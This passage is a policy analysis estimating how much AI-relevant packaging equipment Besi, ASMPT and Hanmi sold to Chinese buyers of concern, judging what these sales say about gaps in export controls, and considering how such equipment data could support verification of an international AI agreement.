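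The accuracy filter is probably the better match for AI-relevant tools, because accuracy limits what a machine can do. Besi's definition of advanced packaging is looser, and includes moulding equipment and packages that combine several components, such as those in phones. The 70% is also a share of revenue in one part of the report and a share of *system* revenue in another. The second wording would exclude spare parts and service, which made up 15% of revenue in 2025. If it is right, advanced packaging machines were about 60% of total revenue, and the two filters give nearly the same answer.

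Converting euro amounts into numbers of machines is much harder. Besi's wafer-level systems (its hybrid bonders and newest TC bonder) cost €2 million to €3.5 million each. For its other products, Besi says only that a significant part of revenue comes from machines with an average price above €400,000.

| Part of 2025 China revenue | Value | Machines at €3.5 million | Machines at €2 million | Machines at €400,000 |
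|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | €207 million | 59 | 104 | 518 |
| 70% (advanced packaging) | €145 million | 41 | 73 | 363 |
| 60% (under 7 microns) | €124 million | 36 | 62 | 311 |
| Each 10% | €21 million | 6 | 10 | 52 |

All of these counts are somewhat too high, because some of the revenue was for spare parts and service.

The columns for expensive machines can't be right for the larger rows. Besi received orders for just over 150 hybrid bonders worldwide between 2021 and 2025, or about 30 a year, and one logic chipmaker installed 30 of them in 2025. China can't plausibly have taken 36 to 62 wafer-level systems in a single year, even if some were TC bonders. A share of about 10% of China revenue, or 6 to 10 machines, is more plausible, though even that assumes Chinese buyers had access to the newest models and wanted them. Most of the €124 million would then have come from flip-chip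 and multi-module bonders, perhaps a few hundred machines.

### Why the worldwide mix may not fit China

China accounted for 35% of Besi's revenue, so its product mix has a large effect on the company-wide average but isn't fixed by it. If *c* is the share of China revenue from machines accurate to under 7 microns, and *r* is the share everywhere else, then

0.35*c* + 0.65*r* = 0.60

*c* is 41% if *r* is 70%, and 79% if *r* is 50%. Both results are consistent with everything Besi publishes, so the Chinese figure could be anywhere from €86 million to €163 million.

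Some evidence suggests a figure towards the lower end. Besi says it introduces new technology with the leading chipmakers and later sells cheaper versions to mainstream customers, who are often Asian subcontractors. Its Chinese customers include many such subcontractors, as well as foreign-owned plants that package power and car chips. Chinese subcontractors' AI orders in late 2025 support a higher figure, but they are a better reason to raise the figure for 2026, when much of the revenue should arrive.

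A sensible range for Besi is therefore 40% to 80%, with 60% in the middle for lack of anything better.

### ASMPT

The first step is to subtract sales of circuit-board machines from ASMPT's 2025 China revenue of about $727 million. If these machines make up the same share of revenue in China as they do company-wide, roughly $390 million remains.

ASMPT's advanced packaging revenue was $532 million worldwide, or 30% of its total revenue. That total includes circuit-board machines, so the 30% applies to the $727 million, which gives about $220 million. Applying it to the $390 million would subtract those machines twice and give $117 million.

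The growth rates for China in 2025, about 18% for mainstream products and 12% overall, allow a more specific estimate. If *m* is the mainstream share of the HK$5,065 million of Chinese sales in 2024, advanced packaging sales in China in 2025 were

HK$5,065 million × (1.12 − 1.18*m*)

| Mainstream share of Chinese sales in 2024 | Advanced packaging sales in China in 2025 | Share of China revenue |
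|---|---|---|
| 60% | About $267 million | 37% |
| 74% (the company-wide share) | About $160 million | 22% |
| 85% | About $76 million | 10% |

Even if ASMPT's Chinese business had the same mix as the rest of the company in 2024, it no longer did in 2025, and the $220 million figure is too high by more than a third. An 85% mainstream share is also plausible, because much of ASMPT's business in China is wire bonders, ordinary die bonders and circuit-board machines.

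The category also includes tools that aren't relevant to AI, such as machines for optical components and some circuit-board equipment that assembles radio modules for base stations. A range of 10% to 30% of China revenue, with a central estimate of 20%, allows for this. For 2025, that means $73 million to $218 million, with a central estimate of $145 million.

Very little of it can be HBM bonders. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) cites TechInsights figures showing that Hanmi sold $247.7 million worth of TC bonders for HBM in the first nine months of 2025. That was 71.2% of the market, and ASMPT had 5.6%, which puts the whole market at about $348 million and ASMPT's sales at about $19 million. At Hanmi's reported price, ASMPT would have sold nine machines worldwide. ASMPT shipped more to memory makers in the last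 quarter, but it seems unlikely that many went to China.

ASMPT doesn't give unit prices, so this calculation uses other companies' prices. The central estimate of $145 million would buy about 70 machines at the price of a Hanmi TC bonder, or about 320 at Besi's price of €400,000. The second number is probably closer for flip-chip bonders.

### Hanmi

For Hanmi, there is a usable price and little doubt about what the machines are for, but no China revenue figure to start from.

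The price comes from Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*. SK hynix ordered 44.2 billion won of TC bonders in June 2026, and industry watchers put the price at roughly 3 billion won each, or about $2.1 million. That makes 14 or 15 machines. A 42.8 billion won order in May 2025 led to a similar estimate. Both estimates divide the contract value by the assumed price, so they can't be used to check that price.

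Chinese buyers may also have paid less per machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Continue TC Bonder Growth* cites a forecast from CTT Research that bonders for HBM4 would cost 30% to 40% more than earlier ones. It also says Hanmi sometimes modified customers' existing machines for HBM3E, which lowered the average price. A Chinese company making HBM2 has no obvious need for the newest model. If 3 billion won is the HBM4 price, an older model would cost about 2.1 to 2.3 billion won, and the same revenue would represent up to 40% more machines.

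The data give only a loose upper limit on the number of machines. Exports were about 41% of Hanmi's sales in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"... Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat* (2025). That comes to 229 billion won. TrendForce says Micron received "dozens of units" that year. Two dozen at 3 billion won each would cost 72 billion won, leaving 157 billion won for all other foreign customers and all other products. If all of that had been for TC bonders going to China, it would have paid for 52 machines.

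For the first nine months of 2025, the TechInsights figure of $247.7 million implies about 120 HBM bonders for all customers. SK hynix's May order accounts for about 15 and Micron's reported order for about 50, assuming Hanmi delivered both by September. That leaves about 55. At 3 billion won per machine, the ceiling for the two periods together is a little over 100 machines. The true number is probably far lower, because SK hynix and Micron also placed other orders.

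If press reports are right, at least some TC bonders reached China. TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025) cites industry sources who told the Korean outlet New Daily that Hanmi had supplied TC bonders to Chinese clients in 2024. It isn't clear how long the shipments continued. In May 2025, EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told its Chinese clients it would stop shipping the machines. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relays the story as a rumour. If it is true, nearly all of China's machines arrived within about a year and a half.

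The same article says that China's leading DRAM maker began mass-producing HBM2 only in late 2024, so large purchases before that year seem unlikely. The scenarios for Hanmi are 10 machines (a development line), 30 (a guess) and 100. At 3 billion won per machine and 1,400 won to the dollar, these would be worth $21 million, $64 million and $214 million.

### Three companies over four years

Extending the estimate to 2022–2025 requires estimating China's share of Besi's revenue in 2023, which is missing. The share was 25.9% in 2022 and 33.6% in 2024. If the 2023 share fell between those two, €150 million to €195 million of Besi's €578.9 million in revenue that year came from China. Using the midpoint of that range, we estimate Besi's China revenue over the four years at about €770 million, or $840 million at each year's average exchange rate.

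ASMPT's China revenue is missing for 2022 and 2023, so the estimate assumes it was the same in each of those years as in 2024. This gives a total of $2,670 million over the four years, including revenue from circuit-board machines. For Hanmi, the estimate uses the number of machines instead of revenue.

The only published ratio for the share going to buyers of concern comes from Korea. TrendForce reports that an industry expert cited by Nikkei Asia said roughly half of Korea's chip-equipment exports to China went to Chinese memory firms and the rest to the Samsung and SK hynix plants there. That ratio covers all chip equipment and a different set of buyers, so using 50% for Besi and ASMPT is little better than a guess. The low and high cases use 25% and 75%.

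| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Besi**, China revenue | $840 million | $840 million | $840 million |
| AI-relevant | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Not controlled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| To buyers of concern | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *Besi result* | $84 million | $252 million | $504 million |
| **ASMPT**, China revenue | $2,670 million | $2,670 million | $2,670 million |
| AI-relevant | 10% | 20% | 30% |
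| Not controlled | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| To buyers of concern | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *ASMPT result* | $50 million | $240 million | $601 million |
| **Hanmi**, TC bonders to China | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| *Hanmi result* | $21 million | $64 million | $214 million |
| **Total** | **$155 million** | **$556 million** | **$1,319 million** |

The estimate uses a lower uncontrolled share for ASMPT because, as a Singapore company, it may have needed US licences to sell to some buyers from December 2024. In the low case, roughly all of its 2025 sales to buyers of concern count as controlled.

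Adding the three results doesn't count any machine twice, because each company reports only its own sales. Adding customs figures to them would count some machines twice, as would adding Besi's late-2025 orders to its revenue once it had delivered some of those machines.

The central total equals about 260 machines at the price of a Hanmi TC bonder, or about 1,200 at €400,000 each. Besi and ASMPT account for nearly 90% of the total, and most of what they sell in China is cheaper than a TC bonder, so the number is more likely to be in the upper part of that range. But a count of 1,000 would be mostly flip-chip bonders, which can't stack HBM, so Hanmi's 10 to 100 machines matter more for HBM than all the rest.

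Only part of this equipment arrived after the controls began in October 2022. If sales were spread evenly over 2022, excluding the first nine months would cut the central total by about $90 million.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their central values, gives this ranking.

| Assumption | Range tried | Effect on the central $556 million |
|---|---|---|
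| Share going to buyers of concern (Besi and ASMPT) | 25% to 75% | −$246 million to +$246 million |
| ASMPT's AI-relevant share in China | 10% to 30% | −$120 million to +$120 million |
| Hanmi's machines in China | 10 to 100 | −$43 million to +$150 million |
| Besi's AI-relevant share in China | 40% to 80% | −$84 million to +$84 million |
| Share of ASMPT's sales not controlled | 75% to 100% | −$40 million to +$27 million |
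| ASMPT's revenue in 2022 and 2023 | 25% lower to 25% higher | −$29 million to +$29 million |
| Besi's revenue in 2023 | €150 million to €195 million | −$7 million to +$7 million |

The inputs that widen the estimate's range most are all assumptions. Inputs from audited accounts or the text of the rules are among those that matter least, so better accounting data would hardly help. A reliable list of who bought Besi's and ASMPT's machines would narrow the range more than anything else.

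The low and high cases also exaggerate the spread, because each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining the effects in the table as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of about $260 million to $880 million. This is not a confidence interval, because the ranges that go into it are judgements.

The table omits unit price because the values for Besi and ASMPT are estimated from revenue, so price doesn't affect them. Hanmi's value does depend on price, because it is a number of machines multiplied by 3 billion won. At 2.1 billion won per machine, Hanmi's central result would fall from $64 million to $45 million, and the total would fall to $537 million. Price is the most uncertain assumption in estimating the number of Besi and ASMPT machines, because Besi's published prices run from €400,000 to €3.5 million,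 nearly a ninefold difference.

The largest omission from the estimate is Disco, which sold up to ¥312.9 billion, or about $2.1 billion, in Asia outside Japan in 2025. If a third of those sales were in China, 30% of the Chinese sales were AI-relevant and half of the AI-relevant sales went to buyers of concern, that would be about $105 million in one year, compared with an average of $139 million a year for the other three companies together. All three percentages are invented, but they show that the total for bonders could be a good deal smaller than the total for packaging equipment. The estimate also leaves out smaller sellers of bonders, such as Korea's SEMES, which had 13.1% of the HBM bonder market in the TechInsights data.

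### Comparing the result with customs data

China imported $3.7 billion of assembly and packaging equipment in the first ten months of 2025, or about $4.4 billion for a full year at that rate. Besi's revenue from China and ASMPT's semiconductor revenue from China total about $624 million, which is 14% of the full-year figure. The two companies' actual share of imports is smaller, because both make some of their machines inside China.

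Imports of $3 billion to $5 billion a year add up to $12 billion to $20 billion over four years. The central estimate is 3% to 5% of that total, and the high case is 7% to 11%. These shares are small enough that the customs data are compatible with a wide range of estimates, including the high case. Recorded imports fell by about $146 million from September to October 2025 alone, which is more than the central estimate for an average year.

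Korean export data provide a slightly tighter check on Hanmi. TrendForce, again citing Nikkei Asia, puts Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $1.4 billion in 2024, up 42.4%. If Chinese memory firms bought half of that, they spent about $700 million on Korean equipment. Thirty TC bonders would be 9% of that spending even if they had all arrived in 2024, and a hundred would be about 31%, which looks like a lot for one type of machine.

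The Korean total's rise of 42.4% to $1.4 billion implies exports of about $1 billion in 2023, but David and Stewart counted $2.7 billion for that year. The two totals almost certainly cover different sets of customs codes. A hundred bonders would no longer be noticeable in the larger total.

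## Whether the sales are evidence of a control gap

On the central estimate, Chinese buyers of concern lawfully bought a little over half a billion dollars' worth of AI-relevant packaging machines in four years. Whether those sales show that the export controls failed depends on what "gap" or "loophole" means. People use these words for at least four different things, and sales figures are good evidence for only some of them.

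| Kind of gap | What happens | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No rule lists the machine | A TC bonder goes to a Chinese subcontractor in 2023 | The text of the rules |
| Jurisdiction | A rule lists the machine but doesn't apply to the seller | A bonder ships from an exempt country | The rules, plus where the machine shipped from |
| Enforcement | A controlled machine arrives without the licence it needed | A shell company buys a listed etching tool for a restricted factory | Licence records and the machine's real location |
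| Purpose | A lawful sale helps China get what the controls were meant to deny it | A bonder stacks HBM that China can't legally import | What the machine makes, and what would have happened without it |

Lawful sales can't by themselves show an enforcement gap. If Besi sells €100 million of bonders that need no licence, those sales don't show whether anyone is smuggling the etching tools that do need one. The accounts can't rule smuggling out either, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies disguise who they are to keep buying US technology.

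Officials blur these categories too. In August 2025 BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of a programme that let a handful of foreign chipmakers send equipment to their Chinese plants without individual licences. BIS called the programme a "loophole", although the US government had written the exemption and expanded it in 2023. Nobody had evaded the controls, so the programme was at most a purpose gap.

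The US can also choose to leave a jurisdiction gap. In congressional testimony titled *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that nearly every chipmaking tool contains a chip made with US technology. The foreign-direct-product rules could therefore apply to almost any such tool in the world. Washington exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other allies while it tried to persuade them to tighten their own controls.

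### The argument in four premises

To get from "the machines were sold" to "the controls defeated their own purpose", an argument needs all of these:

1. Machines able to stack HBM or assemble AI processors reached China.
2. No export control covered the sales.
3. Chinese companies used the machines to make products the controls are meant to deny them.
4. If a control had covered the machines, those companies would have made less.

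The audited accounts of Besi and ASMPT are good evidence that AI-relevant machines arrived, though not of how many. For the TC bonders that matter most for HBM, the evidence comes from anonymous sources in the Korean press and is arguably weak. But CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, to several Chinese chip designers, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Stacking DRAM dies requires a bonder of some kind, so CXMT or a partner must have some, though the samples don't show who made them.

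The claim that no control covered the sales is mostly right for US rules. The December 2024 definition of advanced DRAM may have brought plants that stack HBM under the end-use rule, which is the best objection to the claim. But that rule applies only to goods under US jurisdiction, and the shipments to China that Korean sources describe took place in 2024, mostly before the change. Dutch, Korean, Japanese and Singaporean rules could still have covered particular machines, and the sales figures don't show whether they did.

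Evidence of use is strong for memory makers' TC bonders but weak for subcontractors' flip-chip bonders. Toolmakers can reasonably object that most of their Chinese sales are for packaging ordinary chips, and ASMPT's figures support this. The sales could still be evidence of a control gap, because a few dozen TC bonders could matter a good deal for HBM even if 95% of China's packaging-equipment purchases were for chips in cars and washing machines. But *total* packaging-equipment sales are not a valid measure of the gap.

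The remaining claim, that a control would have reduced output, is by far the hardest to support because it concerns something that didn't happen. A control reduces output only if the buyer can't use machines it already has, buy from a country that hasn't joined the control, or switch to a Chinese supplier. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against settling such questions by anecdote. It notes that the United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and that China now dominates production of both. The rest of this section is mostly about whether packaging tools are different.

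### The case for wider controls

McGuire would extend the China-wide list to every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. He argues that controls on named companies can't keep up because Chinese chipmakers set up new subsidiaries faster than BIS can list them, sometimes across the street from a factory already listed. A countrywide rule doesn't depend on the exporter finding out who the buyer really is.

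His best evidence of a jurisdiction gap comes from the congressional investigation. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies that US firms could not freely supply, while their total sales to China grew by only 50%. This is much better evidence than anything available for packaging, because the investigators knew who the customers were and could compare restricted buyers with the rest. Besi's and ASMPT's published accounts don't allow that comparison.

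Some evidence also suggests that wider rules work. McGuire reports that US toolmakers' sales to restricted factories slowed in the three months after BIS extended its rules to foreign-made tools in December 2024. But three months is a short period, and buyers may have placed orders early, before the rules changed.

All of this concerns front-end equipment, but the 300-millimetre proposal, read literally, would also cover some packaging machines. These include grinders that thin whole wafers and hybrid bonders that place dies on wafers, since both process 300-millimetre wafers, but not flip-chip bonders that attach finished assemblies to substrates. The rule would have little effect on Disco or on Besi's shipments from the Netherlands unless Washington also ended the exemptions for allies, as McGuire recommends.

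### The toolmakers' case

Toolmakers and their supporters argue that revenue from China pays for research that keeps Western firms ahead, and that a ban would give Chinese customers a reason to fund those firms' competitors. CSIS summarises both arguments and then disputes them.

For a company like Besi, the revenue argument is serious only against a broad ban. Besi's gross margin was 63.3% in 2025, according to its annual report. If Chinese sales earned the same margin, they contributed about €131 million of gross profit, equal to 76% of the company's operating income of €173.1 million. Losing all of it would force large cuts, and Besi's research budget was only €81 million. If its hybrid bonders and newest TC bonder made up 10% of China revenue, banning only those machines would reduce gross profit by about €13 million, or 8% of operating income. Someone could therefore accept the toolmakers'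 figures and still support controls on a few machine types.

On competitors, CSIS replies that China decided to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for Chinese-made equipment, including half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre processes by 2020. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the October 2022 rules. CSIS concludes that no change in US policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools.

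That shows that substitution can happen without controls. Controls might still speed it up, as one of CSIS's own examples suggests. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers working to remove American tools from its supply chain, because it feared future controls. CSIS accepts that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want domestic tools more, but argues that wanting them isn't the same as being able to build them.

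Chinese firms are building substitutes for packaging machines even though most of these machines stayed off the US control list. This supports CSIS's position, but only partly, because buyers had watched front-end controls tighten every year and had good reason to expect controls on packaging next.

### What the front-end comparison can show

If controls held back sales of front-end equipment but not packaging equipment, the two should have diverged, and at first glance they did. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) summarises Nikkei's figures for the financial year to March 2026. Combined China sales at three front-end companies, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric, fell nearly 20%, while those at Disco, which sells packaging equipment, rose nearly 10%. Advantest's China sales rose about 20%, but it makes test equipment, so its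 growth isn't evidence about packaging.

The five companies together sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment to China, down either 10% or 12% (the article gives both figures). It is also not entirely clear from the article whether Disco's 10% refers to China or to all its markets, but it probably refers to China, since Disco's worldwide sales rose 11% that year.

A better method compares each company's growth in China with its growth in the rest of the world, which removes the effect of any boom or slump common to both. Disco's sales may have grown slightly more slowly in China than elsewhere, which is not what one would expect from a rush to buy uncontrolled tools.

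| Company and period | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi, 2025 | +1% | −5% | +6 points |
| ASMPT, 2025 | +12% | +9% | +3 points |
| Disco, year to March 2026 | Just under +10% | About +12% | About −2 points |
| Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, year to March 2026 | Nearly −20% | – | – |

The Disco row assumes that China accounts for 30% to 40% of its sales, and ASMPT's figures include circuit-board machines. Even so, the differences are small. None of the three packaging companies had the kind of surge that front-end suppliers had earlier. McGuire reports that Chinese buyers took 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion lithography machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024.

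Besi's statement that trade restrictions didn't harm its revenue or orders would also be true if a few machines had needed licences and other sales had made up for them. It is not evidence of what customers in China did with the machines.

There are several reasons not to read the gap between Disco and the front-end companies as the effect of the controls.

One problem with the comparison is that both groups contain uncontrolled tools, because many front-end machines can still go to Chinese factories that make older chips. A fair test would compare sales of listed and unlisted front-end tools, ideally from the same company, to the same kind of buyer.

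The two markets also run on different cycles. Besi's orders fell 42% between 2021 and 2023, from €939.1 million to €548.3 million, and in 2025 it still described the recovery in assembly equipment as delayed. CSIS found that front-end suppliers' Chinese sales were growing strongly in those years. In any one year, packaging sales might rise while front-end sales fall just because their cycles differ. A comparison should cover at least one full cycle, say 2021 to 2026.

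The decline also came too late to be a simple effect of the controls. The US rules date from October 2022, but Nikkei calls the decline in the year to March 2026 the Japanese companies' first ever. Two other explanations fit better.

### Buying ahead of controls

CSIS thinks front-end sales were strong up to 2024 most likely because Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules and bought early. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. The next month, a Lam Research executive similarly described Chinese customers stocking up. Some of the tools had probably not been installed yet.

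Suppose a chipmaker needs ten machines a year and buys thirty in 2024. It then buys none in 2025 or 2026, whether or not a government bans the machine in the meantime. An analyst who looked only at 2024 would think the factory had grown three times as fast as it had, and one who looked only at 2025 would attribute the whole fall in sales to the ban.

Chinese buyers may also have bought bonders early, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had a motive, especially after the new rules of December 2024. Besi attributes its Chinese AI orders in late 2025 to demand for AI applications, though they could include some advance buying. The table above shows no surge in its China revenue.

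If buyers did stock up, the case for a new control is weaker in one respect, because a ban would take away less the longer governments wait.

### Chinese-made substitutes

The other explanation for falling front-end sales is that Chinese factories are buying Chinese tools. TrendForce, citing the Japanese outlet Newswitch, says that chipmakers in China must now buy more than half of the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers and that the target for older processes will rise to around 70% by 2027.

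CSIS put Chinese firms' share of their home market at 9.6% in 2023 and cited another estimate of 15%. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites a Chinese research firm's finding that in 2025 Chinese firms received 23% of the money spent on new equipment and made 35% of the machines installed in factories, up from 25% a year earlier. The installed share is probably higher because it counts machines rather than money, and Chinese machines are cheaper. The gains are concentrated in etching, deposition and similar tools, which Tokyo Electron and Kokusai sell, and are much smaller in lithography.

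Packaging tools are at an earlier stage, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews' *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026):

- Naura has launched two hybrid bonders, and customers have begun adopting the one that places dies on a wafer.
- AMEC, known for etching tools, has a machine that cuts wafers with plasma instead of a blade. Major Chinese customers are still testing it. The company wants to cover at least 70% of the equipment types needed for advanced packaging within five years.
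- Hwatsing has supplied polishing tools to a leading Chinese memory maker's HBM line, and in the first half of 2026 it shipped its first 12-inch wafer thinner for advanced memory.

These machines compete with Disco's and Besi's products, but most have only just reached customers. Disco's growth in China may therefore be due as much to the lack of a proven local rival as to the lack of a US control. If so, Disco's sales would start falling in a few years even without government action.

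TC bonders are missing from that list. In May 2025, EE Times China, as relayed by TrendForce, named PrecisioNext as the only Chinese contender and described its machines as unproven in mass production and suitable for only a few bonding methods. That assessment is a year and a half old, and the industry changes quickly. If it still holds, a control on TC bonders would be the most likely of any packaging equipment control to have an effect.

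### The reported halt at Hanmi

The same EE Times China article reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping TC bonders. If Hanmi did stop, the effect on Chinese HBM would be the closest thing to a test of what a formal ban could do. EE Times China expected growth in HBM capacity to slow sharply. It also expected lower yields, which could raise the cost of a wafer by nearly 30%.

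Hanmi, its customers and the Korean government do not appear to have publicly confirmed the rumoured halt, and later events weakly suggest that it didn't happen. Hanmi was still promoting new bonders in Shanghai in March 2026. Chiang's *China 2.5D packaging demand surges, supporting Korean backend equipment growth* calls China a critical source of growth for Korean suppliers and says demand for advanced packaging tools is exceeding expectations. Both facts are still consistent with the rumour, because Hanmi could have stopped selling HBM bonders to memory makers while offering 2.5D bonders to subcontractors.

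Korean export totals don't settle the question. The reported $1.4 billion in chip equipment exports to China is for 2024, before the supposed halt, and a 2025 total wouldn't help much either. If Hanmi had shipped 30 TC bonders to China over eighteen months, at 3 billion won each, stopping would reduce exports by about $43 million a year. That is 3% of the 2024 total, a drop that would be hard to detect in exports that had just grown 42% in one year. Even with 100 bonders, the drop would be about 10%.

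Roughly half of Korea's equipment exports to China went to Samsung's and SK hynix's own plants, and BIS withdrew the licence exemption for foreign-owned plants in August 2025. A fall in exports after that could also reflect the new paperwork. The best available test would be to compare average monthly exports from Incheon to China under the two bonder codes for several months before and after May 2025. A sudden drop to near zero would be fairly convincing, though it still wouldn't distinguish a refusal to sell from a lack of orders.

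Hanmi's own sales are an even poorer test. They reached a record in 2025, but Chiang and Chen report in *Hanmi confident in securing all HBM4 equipment orders* that half of sales in the first half of that year went to Taiwan, so growth there could have hidden a loss of sales to China. In the first quarter of 2026, sales fell 65.5% from a year earlier, to 50.9 billion won. That fall is weak evidence of a halt in sales to China, because Herald Business says observers widely blamed it on delays in orders and in recognising revenue.

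In April 2025 a Korean report, cited by TrendForce, said Chinese memory makers planned to introduce HBM3E in 2027. CXMT was making it in small quantities by August 2026. So if Hanmi did stop selling, that didn't keep CXMT from reaching HBM3E ahead of the reported schedule. CXMT may have had enough bonders already, found another supplier, or used Chinese machines, or Hanmi may never have stopped. A halt could still have limited CXMT, which might have reached higher volumes or better yields with more of Hanmi's machines.

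### Chinese HBM output and what limits it

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported the small-scale production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called it "risk production", meaning early manufacturing before a product has passed all its tests. Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were trying out the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

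The most detailed account is a Reuters story from late October 2026, based on two unnamed people familiar with the plans. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT was going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough memory, and some were seeking restricted HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Any restricted HBM that reaches them is evidence of a gap in enforcing the control on HBM, not the controls on machines.

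China is still short of HBM despite the packaging machines it has bought, which suggests that the controls are still having an effect. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their efforts to expand production.

It is much less clear whether bonders are part of the problem. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, appears to split CXMT's yield into 30% for the front end and 70% for the back end, which multiply to 21%, matching the overall figure. But the split may be a mix-up, because the sentence is garbled and the Reuters story that the item cites gives 30% as the top of CXMT's overall range and 70% as SK hynix's yield. The split still illustrates how the two stages interact.

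Let *D* be the number of DRAM dies a factory makes in a month, *f* the share that work, *n* the number of dies in a stack, *K* the number of stacks its bonders can attempt, and *b* the share of those stacks that work. The number of good stacks is

*Q* = min(*D* × *f* / *n*, *K*) × *b*

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 dies a month with a front-end yield of 30%. It has enough good dies for 3,750 eight-layer stacks, and with a back-end yield of 70%, 2,625 of those stacks work. If its bonders could handle 5,000 stacks a month, an export control that removed a quarter of them would not reduce output, because the remaining bonders could still stack all the good dies.

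If the front-end yield doubles to 60%, there are enough dies for 7,500 stacks, but the bonders can attempt only 5,000, of which 3,500 succeed. Losing a quarter of the bonders would then cut output to 2,625. A control on the *number* of bonders therefore matters more as the front end improves, and may hardly matter today.

The *quality* of the bonders matters at either stage. A back-end yield of 70% over eight layers means each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time, if bonding is the only source of failure and every layer is equally risky. If a poorer machine succeeded on each layer 90% of the time, only 43% of stacks would work, and output in the original example would fall from 2,625 to about 1,600, even with bonders idle. This is the most plausible way a control on the best TC bonders could have reduced Chinese HBM output so far. Confirming this would require CXMT's separate yields for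 the two stages and the make of the bonders on its line.

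## Whether the same data could monitor a treaty

The estimates so far concern past sales, which most buyers and sellers had little reason to hide. If the United States, China and other countries agreed by treaty to limit how many AI chips they make, inspectors would have to check that each declared packaging plant had the machines its government reported, and look for packaging lines that no government had declared. An estimate of past sales can be off by a factor of two and still help someone judge the export controls, but an inspector who suspects a hidden line needs to know how many machines are missing, what they can do and where they went.

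Data good enough for that job would have to meet five requirements:

- They cover every AI-relevant machine, including those made in the country under inspection and those installed before the treaty.
- They distinguish a TC bonder from a cheap die bonder and give the site where it stands.
- They arrive before a hidden line has made many chips.
- The government under inspection can't alter them without someone noticing.
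- They raise few false alarms, because each one costs an inspection or a diplomatic quarrel.

Buying a bonder wouldn't in itself break an agreement that limits chips. Even perfect equipment data would only tell inspectors where to look.

### What proposals for AI agreements would track

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, a technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared data centre. It would monitor the making of HBM and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council, which would start with the United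 States and China as members, could also cap total output.

Under the draft, members can normally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but every transfer of AI chip manufacturing equipment needs the council's consensus, even within one country. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years while a factory can keep making them for much longer, so a country could join, build up its industry and then leave. If bonders count as AI chip manufacturing equipment, the US government could veto a Chinese company's purchase of a Chinese bonder, and the Chinese government could veto American purchases. That would give inspectors excellent records, but it's hard to imagine either government agreeing soon.

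Equipment gets less attention in other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three would inspect chip factories, and only two would control exports of factory equipment. The comparison has no separate category for customs statistics, and the nearest ones are detecting illegal chip trade and financial intelligence.

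Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a hidden factory can't make frontier AI chips today because the work is too complex and the site would be too big. They expect this to become less true if dangerous AI needs less computing power in future, and say that tracking equipment as well as chips would then help. Their argument is about chip factories in general, and it is weaker for packaging, which needs less space and fewer machines. But a hidden packaging line would still need finished dies from a front-end factory. Their argument also relies on only three companies making HBM. CXMT, since reported to be producing HBM3E on a small scale, would be a fourth.

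Two other papers describe what inspectors could do at a declared plant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document each transfer of components along the supply chain. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a factory has the capacity it claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the practice of comparing a building with its declared design from nuclear inspections. The paper applies this to data centres, to check for hidden rooms built for undeclared chips, but the same check would suit a packaging plant.

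### How large a purchase would stand out

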